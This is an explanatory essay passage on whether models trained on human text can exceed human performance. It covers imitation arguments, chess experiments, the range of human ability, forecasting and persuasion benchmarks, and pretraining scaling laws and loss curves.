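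Results sections are one of several examples that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses to make this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He also imagines a web page that lists the products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but the model sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, someone may polish an essay for days, but the model must predict it with a fixed amount of computation per word. A model that predicts human errors also need not make as many itself, just as an actress who plays you well enough to guess which mistakes you will make isn't thereby as error-prone as you are.

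Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters reasonably objected. Neither task has a single difficulty. Text prediction is easy to do badly and impossible for anyone to do perfectly, and the lowest conceivable loss is little guide to the loss a particular network will reach. Yudkowsky endorsed a milder reading, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That is correct, and it is enough to answer the person at the housewarming party. But rewarding a network for factoring large numbers doesn't make it able to factor them, and Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't manage it when the primes are large.

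A model can predict text better than people can and still be far worse than them at most other tasks. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next word in a text, and the people did worse than even fairly small models. Those small models were very bad at most of what people now use chatbots for. They apparently predicted better because they were better at many small regularities of text.

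Text also contains the output of systems that outperform people at some task. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses the example of games between copies of the chess engine Stockfish. Even if a person uploaded the games, a model can only reach a low loss on them by predicting Stockfish's moves. One could then use the model as a chess engine by asking it to continue a Stockfish game and playing the moves it predicts. The post argues that human authorship of the web doesn't prevent a language model from learning this, but doesn't predict that one will.

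In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would assess each move, then had it play the move it rated highest without looking ahead. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 at fast chess, higher than nearly every human player's, though it remained weaker than Stockfish. Imitation produced play beyond almost all people in this case because Stockfish already played at that level.

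Where no such teacher exists, the model would have to find the pattern in raw observations. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), the economist Tom Cunningham imagines a model that has read centuries of astronomical records and picked up a cycle that no astronomer noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should give the answer a person would give, since that is what usually follows a question. It would reveal what it had learned only if the prompt were worded like a record, such as "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Cunningham had no clear real example of a language model doing this.

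### One model, many specialists

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, makes the best-known version of the argument that broad training data lets models surpass people. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) gives two reasons why human performance on a task is not an upper bound for a model. First, models train on far more text than anybody could read, which gives them more to memorise and perhaps to combine. Second, reinforcement learning can reward a helpful response that nobody has demonstrated.

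The second reason, that a model can learn from people's judgements, is a good one because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. But it doesn't show that a model can pass human level by imitation. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model was trained on people's judgements of summaries, and raters then preferred its summaries to human ones about 70% of the time. He adds that it isn't clear whether the human summarisers were trying to meet the raters' criteria, so the comparison may overstate the model's ability.

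Breadth, on the other hand, needs nothing except text. Suppose a hydrologist and an entomologist are each right 90% of the time in their own subject and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions about water and insects, each scores 60%. If 95% of the writing on each subject comes from its specialist, a perfect imitator of the combined text scores

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87%

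in both subjects, well above either author. Nothing clever has happened. The writers simply chose their topics sensibly, so a question about water mostly calls up text by people who know about water.

With the writing split evenly, the imitator drops back to 60%, and if each of them mostly wrote about the other's subject, it would get 33%. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove the general condition for two writers *a* and *b*. Let *r* be how well each does on a question and *g* the share of the text on that question that each wrote. For the imitator to beat both, the average over the test of

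(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b)

has to be above zero. In other words, people have to write more where they know more. Cunningham points out that this fails for some subjects. People who write about astrology are mostly believers, and when he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts.

Abreu and colleagues also tested the idea by training GPT-2, a small model, on text from simulated experts who each knew part of a large web of facts about invented people and places. The model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own areas.

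Cunningham has a useful scale for which people such a model outdoes:

| Cunningham's grade of "superhuman" | The model's error is no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | The average of people's errors |
| Medium | The error of people's averaged answer |
| Strong | The error of the best single person |
| Super-strong | The error of whichever person does best on each question |

The imitator above is superhuman in the strong sense because it beats both scientists overall, though it doesn't beat the hydrologist on water. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach every grade except the last, which is roughly the standard a whole field would meet if each question went to the right expert.

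### How averaging removes errors

A crowd can also be right more often than its members, even when they all know about the same things. Take 101 judges who answer a yes-or-no question, each right 60% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is the sum of the binomial probabilities

Σ C(101, *m*) × 0.6*ᵐ* × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻*ᵐ*, for *m* from 51 to 101

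which comes to about 98%. With three judges the majority is right only 65% of the time, and with eleven, 75%. The improvement comes entirely from the errors cancelling out, and it disappears if the judges tend to make the same ones:

| How the judges go wrong (each is right 60% of the time overall) | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 98% |
| On half the questions, all copy one reference book that is right 60% of the time | 79% |
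| On 40% of questions, something misleads them, so each is right only 40% of the time; on the rest, 73% | 61% |
| On every question, all copy the same book | 60% |

On the misleading questions in the third row, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, much less often than any individual, because voting reinforces shared mistakes as well as shared correct answers.

A language model can hold this sort of vote without extra training, because its probabilities reflect how many writers favour each answer. At a setting called temperature 1, the model picks answers in proportion to those probabilities. Lowering the temperature *τ* exaggerates the differences by raising each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling so that they add up to one. In the Australian example, the model picks Canberra 70% of the time at temperature 1, 84% at 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1. So a model can avoid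 people's mistakes when it answers, even though pretraining forced it to match them. But if most writers believed the capital was Sydney, a low temperature would make the model wrong almost every time.

When a question has many possible answers, a model can give the right one even if most of the experts it learned from get it wrong. In another of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each of 100 simulated experts had only 20% of the facts right, with random errors in place of the rest. At the lowest temperature, the model was over 80% accurate, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was the most common. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts, as the proof in *Transcendence* predicts.

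### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on human chess games. They used about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023 to train transformers with 50 million weights to predict the text of the moves. They trained each model only on games by players rated no higher than a fixed limit, and did not give the models the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

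| Highest rating in the training games | Rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than the limit |

At a low temperature, the model almost always plays its most probable move. This greatly improves the play of the model trained on the weakest players. A player rated 500 points above another can expect to score about 95% of the points in a match between them. At temperature 1, the model no longer had an advantage over the players it was trained on.

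The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from. Weak players mostly make sensible moves between blunders, and different players blunder in different ways. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

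Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model gained nothing because its training games were not varied enough. In their account, a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player lacks understanding that a 2000 player has, and most other 1500 players lack it too. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, but could measure this only in positions that came up often, mainly openings and endgames. Both successful models also stopped at about 1500, which may mean that a small network playing without seeing the board can't do better, whatever games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help to tell these explanations apart.

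The effect also appears outside this experiment. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* noted that the weaker Maia bots, chess programs built to play like people of a given rating, seem to play well above the level of the games they learned from. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions.

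They caution that removing errors offers no evidence that a model could produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

### Knowledge that nobody had

Averaging and breadth both work only if the right answer is already in the text. A harder case is a question nobody can answer, although different people know parts of the answer. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil changes the blood, and another described blood changes in Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Hardly anyone had read both. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support.

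Abreu and colleagues tried this on a small scale. One simulated expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country that town is in. They then asked a Llama model with a billion weights for the person's country of birth, which neither expert could give. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the training facts in various ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%, because each step then required only a fact that one of the experts knew.

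So imitation can yield conclusions that no author had reached, at least short ones. The scientific literature probably contains a lot of undiscovered knowledge of this kind, and a model that has read all of it is well placed to find some. But both facts still had to be in the training data. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", where the ability itself is new. Cunningham's hypothetical astronomer-model would be an example, as would a model that could fill in the chemist's table for experiments nobody had run. Pretraining rewards both abilities, but there is little evidence that imitation alone produces either.

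The leading models no longer learn by imitation alone, so their recent successes don't settle whether learning from human data caps a model at human level. Sutton said in Shanghai that current models cannot discover knowledge by themselves. Four months later, Claude did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, even allowing for Alpöge's guidance. It is easier to reconcile with Sutton's view of human data, because Claude's training includes reinforcement learning and Lean could check each step of the proof.

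The checking matters because averaging at a low temperature removes whatever few people would write, which includes brilliant new ideas as well as blunders. A high temperature lets those ideas through, along with far more nonsense. The probabilities can't separate the ideas from the nonsense, because they measure only how likely a person would be to write something. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played its 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the part of the program that imitated human players gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it because the rest of the program had calculated that it was good.

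## The case that nothing special happens at the human level

AlphaGo's calculations worked the same way whether its moves were worse or better than Lee Sedol's. People who expect AI to surpass humans generally think the same is true of most abilities. They see the human level as just where one species ended up, and see no reason for a method that reaches it to stop there.

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are the best-known defenders of this argument. They hold that all humans are close together on any wide scale of ability, and that the limits on brains don't apply to computers.

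### From the village idiot to Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky put a village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point on the scale of intelligence, with a chimpanzee and a mouse far behind. Most people picture the four spaced more or less evenly. Scott Alexander applied Yudkowsky's view to AI in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If that scale is right, machines might take decades to get from mouse to chimp to ordinary person, and then reach Einstein the next day.

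One reason to place all humans close together on a scale of intelligence is that their brains are so alike. Einstein's brain had the same parts as his neighbours' brains, in the same arrangement. Evolution took tens of millions of years to get from something mouse-like to an ape, but the difference between Einstein and his neighbours required no further evolution.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes physical limits on brains. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain can be no more than 60 centimetres across if a signal has to cross it and come back within a hundredth of a second. With signals travelling at the speed of light, a computer could be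 1,500 kilometres across and meet the same time limit.

Bostrom doubts that human intelligence is the highest evolution could have produced. People started a technological civilisation about as soon as they were clever enough to, so we are probably close to the stupidest species that could have done it.

But this argument is about brains. Deep learning could still have a limit of its own, and faster computers don't fix a bad method. The argument does show that, unless a model learns only by imitation, its limit would have nothing to do with ours. The limit could fall anywhere, so it would be a coincidence if it fell between the village idiot and Einstein. How unlikely that is depends on how far apart those two are.

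### How wide the human range is

The best and worst human performers may be quite far apart. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of scientific laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones, even though the bottom ones had been good enough to get hired. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same objection to Yudkowsky's line. On many tasks, the typical practitioner seems much closer to a complete beginner than to the best.

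The answer also depends on the units. Alexander tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimp's score is five times the mouse's, while the human's is only three times the chimp's, so the step from mouse to chimp is bigger as a ratio. But the step from chimp to human is bigger in points, at 5 compared with 2. Nobody knows which comparison is right, or whether the quotient measures intelligence well enough for either to matter.

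Human brains are much alike, but an engineer who has built a machine as smart as the least intelligent people may still have most of the work to do to match the smartest. Every generation picks up new harmful mutations, and some of them presumably make brains work less well. AI Impacts points out that you can often make a machine worse by breaking a part at random, which doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. People could therefore differ a lot in ability even if it were very hard to build anything smarter than the smartest of them.

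### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts has also studied when machines first matched beginners, and when they matched the best humans, at individual tasks.

| Task | Matched beginners | Reached or passed the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | At least 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | About 20 |
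| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends the crossing in 2006, when a program's rating reached 2902, higher than any human's before or since. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory because winning one match doesn't make a program the better player overall. In draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the program Chinook drew six games in 1994 with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, to mark the end of the crossing. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, warns that the result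 depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

The entry for photographs is the least reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. The "beginner" score, 81%, was the median of five people drawn from AI Impacts staff and their friends. The "best people" score, 94.9%, came from the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. A more motivated group of beginners would have changed the estimated time to cross the human range.

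In medical imaging, the time programs took to cross the human range depends heavily on the starting point. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says programs took about ten years to reach expert level at detecting this eye disease, but gives the dates as 1996 and 2016. Those twenty years covered only the last part of the range, because the 1996 program was already close to the experts. It caught 88% of cases, compared with the ophthalmologists' 82%, but correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with their 95%.

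Progress in Go can look fast or slow in the same way. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* used it as an example of a sudden jump, because no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following March. AI Impacts' longer-term view of Go progress persuaded him that the jump was unusual. Programs had played at amateur level for decades, then went from there to beating Lee Sedol in six months.

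Chess took so long partly because programs searched through possible moves and replies, and even with good pruning, each extra move of depth takes roughly six times as much computing. If computers double in speed every two years, a program gains one move of depth about every five years. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the rise in chess ratings to faster computers and the rest to better programs. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering, so its progress wasn't tied to hardware speed in the same way. In image recognition, a huge collection of labelled images and fast graphics cards were both available by 2012, and progress was quick once somebody combined them with a deep network.

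The range of human skill that a model has to cross also depends on how much people practice. People have studied chess for centuries, so champions are far better than beginners. The range is much narrower for naming objects in photographs, because hardly anyone trains for years to do it. General-purpose models also bring skills from other tasks to a new one. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, they passed the median human tester within months, though the median tester is not an expert player.

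This limits what we can infer about Yudkowsky's line from the crossing times. Every chess champion was once a beginner with the same brain, so a large part of the range in the table is the difference between untrained and trained people. The history is good evidence against expecting machines to go quickly from novice to champion at everything, but it is weaker evidence about the distance between the idiot and Einstein.

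Results in chess and Go support the claim that machines don't stop at the top of the human range. By 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, 676 points above the human record. If the two rating lists are comparable, the program would take about 98% of the points in a match against the best human player in history. In Go, the October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

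But a list of tasks on which machines have crossed the whole human range leaves out any task on which they got stuck partway. AI Impacts thought robot hands were still at the low end of human dexterity, and in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

### When the task sets the limit

Draughts is the only game in the table where progress has ended. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position, and no player, however intelligent, can do better against a perfect opponent.

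The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many real tasks have such a limit and that people are already near it. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and the newsletter of the same name, they predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

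For forecasting, the idea is easy to write down. Suppose an event has probability *p* on the best possible reading of the available information, and a forecaster says *f*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Only the second term comes from the forecaster's error. If *p* is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and a perfect forecaster would still score 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor think the good human teams could gain little more than that 0.01. But nobody can observe *p*. It also changes with the available information, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept when they say that better polling leads to better forecasts.

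In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, Alexander objects that our ancestors were not rewarded for making accurate probability forecasts, so it would be odd if evolution had made us as good at forecasting as anything can be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability has never depended on biology alone, and that modern forecasters also have polls, statistics, software and now AI. That is a fair reply to arguments about the brain's biological limits, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since a team that owns the best AI forecaster can always match it by copying its answers.

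Narayanan gave a different reason for doctors in an interview with EFF, the digital rights group. He said that they are limited by how little medical research has discovered, and that thinking faster wouldn't help. This limit would rise if machines could do the research.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the most useful comparison of bots with human forecasters. Each season, a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. To score the bots, Metaculus takes the log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the log of the professionals' probability, and multiplies the result by 100. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

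| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the real outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals' lead over the top ten bots was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Ranked individually, four professionals still finished above every bot.

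*AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review from May, had projected that models without extra forecasting software would match professional forecasters around June 2027. It estimated that good software was worth about nine months of progress.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which mixes questions generated from data series with questions from prediction markets. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, had a Brier score of 0.081 on it, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

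Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and come from individuals working mostly alone, although teams do better. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. The complaint about old human scores is right, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people forecast live each season. Copying is a more serious problem, because a bot that copies the crowd will stop improving at about the crowd's level even if much more accurate forecasts are possible.

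de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in August that AI was now close to top human performance, having denied it a year earlier. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already false or about to be. For forecasting that is premature, since they predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than people, and so far it has only drawn level.

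Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, suspects that forecasting has little room left to improve. The markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games unpredictable, and puts the odds at 70–30 that AI will forecast far better than the best people. But by its rough estimates, when a good market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, even an ideal forecaster would give it only 54% to 62% on average.

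### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is older and more mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that weren't a tie. Without those details, it did about as well as people.

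Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Their 1,242 participants included quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, and persuaders, who earned money for steering them toward a given answer. When that answer was wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about 46% of the time and the human persuaders about 35%. Quiz takers who were persuaded lost money, but the stakes were far lower than if they had been persuaded to give up their savings.

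However, a 2025 meta-analysis by Lukas Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. None of this work compared models with the best human persuaders, such as experienced salespeople or con artists, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. The work shows that AI can beat ordinary people at some kinds of persuasion, but it does not settle the prediction about trained people.

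### What each kind of limit predicts

Performance can be limited by the brain or machine doing a task, or by the task itself, in which case no learner could do better. These two kinds of limit lead to different expectations in a new domain.

In fields where people are held back by their own limits, they should keep improving when they get more time, better tools or more colleagues, and the best should be far ahead of the rest. A machine that reaches the human range in such a field should go on to surpass the best people, though the chess record suggests that crossing that range may take decades. Mathematics seems to be one of these fields. Fermat's Last Theorem was provable all along, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years, and tools that Fermat never had, to prove it.

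When the task itself limits performance, very different methods should reach about the same score, and extra effort should help people and machines little. AI would then level off near the best human teams. It could still change a lot by being faster and cheaper. The forecast that Alexander bought for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* took five minutes and cost $8, while a human team might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

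We should soon know which kind of limit forecasting has. If the bots lead the Metaculus professionals by ten points a year from now, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about forecasting. If the bots are still level with the professionals while the same models keep improving at other things, that will be evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, provided the bots also stay level on questions with no market price to copy.

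## Has pretraining stopped paying off?

Most people who expect deep learning to stall have in mind a limit of the method, rather than one that no learner could pass, as there may be in forecasting. Since late 2024 they have usually placed that limit in pretraining, saying that bigger models and more text no longer bring much improvement. This is easier to test than most claims about AI's future, because researchers have had a formula for the returns to pretraining since 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published their own loss curves.

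### The formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then looked for an equation that would predict the pretraining loss of each. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*⁰·³⁴ + *B*/*D*⁰·²⁸

where *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7. The second term is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the third is the loss that comes from too little text. Both shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow. *E* never shrinks. It is the error floor of the fitted curve, an estimate of the text's entropy.

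The team then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Here is what the formula gives for Chinchilla and for larger models with the same ratio of tokens to weights. Training takes computing power roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing power.

| Weights | Tokens | Computing power | Size term | Data term | Loss |
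|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.72 |

Each step down the table removes about half of the remaining loss above the floor, so diminishing returns were part of the scaling law from the beginning. A company that gets a smaller improvement from its next hundredfold increase than from its last is seeing what the law predicts. A large model whose loss came out well above the curve would be evidence that scaling had stopped working as predicted. The experiments stopped at about 16 billion weights, though, so the lower rows are a long extrapolation.

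Model size and training text also have to grow together. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many weights as Chinchilla but was trained on only about a fifth as much text. Training it took about as much computing power. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and no lower than 1.85 even for an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the curve. The published constants fit the data poorly, and the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 and that of the model in the second row is 1.89, so the first hundredfold increase in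 computing power lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12.

The correction also raised the estimate of the lowest possible loss from 1.69 to 1.82, a bigger change than the whole gain from that hundredfold increase. The estimate is far too uncertain to support a claim that models are close to that limit.

### What a small drop in loss can hide

The drop from 1.94 to 1.81 looks small for a hundred times the money because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a hard piece of reasoning, such as the last line of a calculation. If an old model gave the right token a probability of 1% and a new one gives it 90%, the loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.0045.

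An important new ability can therefore barely lower the loss, while slightly better guesses about commas and line breaks can lower it much more. The curve is smooth because it adds up thousands of separate improvements, and we can't use the formula to predict which abilities will appear at a loss of 1.85 and which at 1.80. So diminishing returns in loss don't have to mean diminishing returns in what a model can do.

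### The scare of late 2024

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some staff thought it was no better at writing code. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic within days. That same week, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters about the plateau in pretraining. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted "there is no wall". In December, at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet".

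OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, it scored 36.7% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3% on the same exam. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

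GPT-4.5 clearly outscored GPT-4o, so the scores don't support the conclusion many people drew, that bigger models had stopped being better. GPT-4.5's problem was that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had just become a far cheaper way to get the same kind of improvement, and sensible companies moved their money there.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders had to guess how the loss had changed until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is measured on a fixed collection of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) lists four of the values. The last column converts each loss *L* into a probability, e⁻ᴸ, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

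| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

These numbers are lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the two sets can't be compared.

Surprisingly, the loss hardly changed in the middle of the curve, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The exception is GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So GPT-4.5, supposedly proof that pretraining was finished, was OpenAI's best-pretrained release for about a year.

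People who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were right about OpenAI's main line of models, since nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. But they were wrong to treat the stall as permanent. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and then fell quickly.

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is about seven times the first, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The first line is also only a rough description, because the loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the line falls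 over the whole period before the break. The early data look more like one step followed by a long flat stretch.

OpenAI also described what its models could do at different points on the curve. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared at losses below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when, at about 0.76, solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in staff chat threads. Pachocki expects something comparable between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what it will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

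We should be careful about reading these as thresholds. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses but very different abilities, so a model's abilities at a given loss also depend on its training after pretraining.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Both companies released their figures as part of a discussion about agreed limits on AI development. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The companies use different test texts, so the curves don't show whose models have the lower loss.

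Even so, if the flat stretch between 2023 and 2025 had occurred because pretraining as a method stopped yielding gains, it should have stopped yielding them for Anthropic too.

### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small and that the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

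A new tokenizer matters because OpenAI's figures are averages per token. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 270 in total. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 270 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could be missing from the chart. In that case, correcting the figures would make the flat stretch less flat and the later acceleration smaller. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have produced a steep fall two years later.

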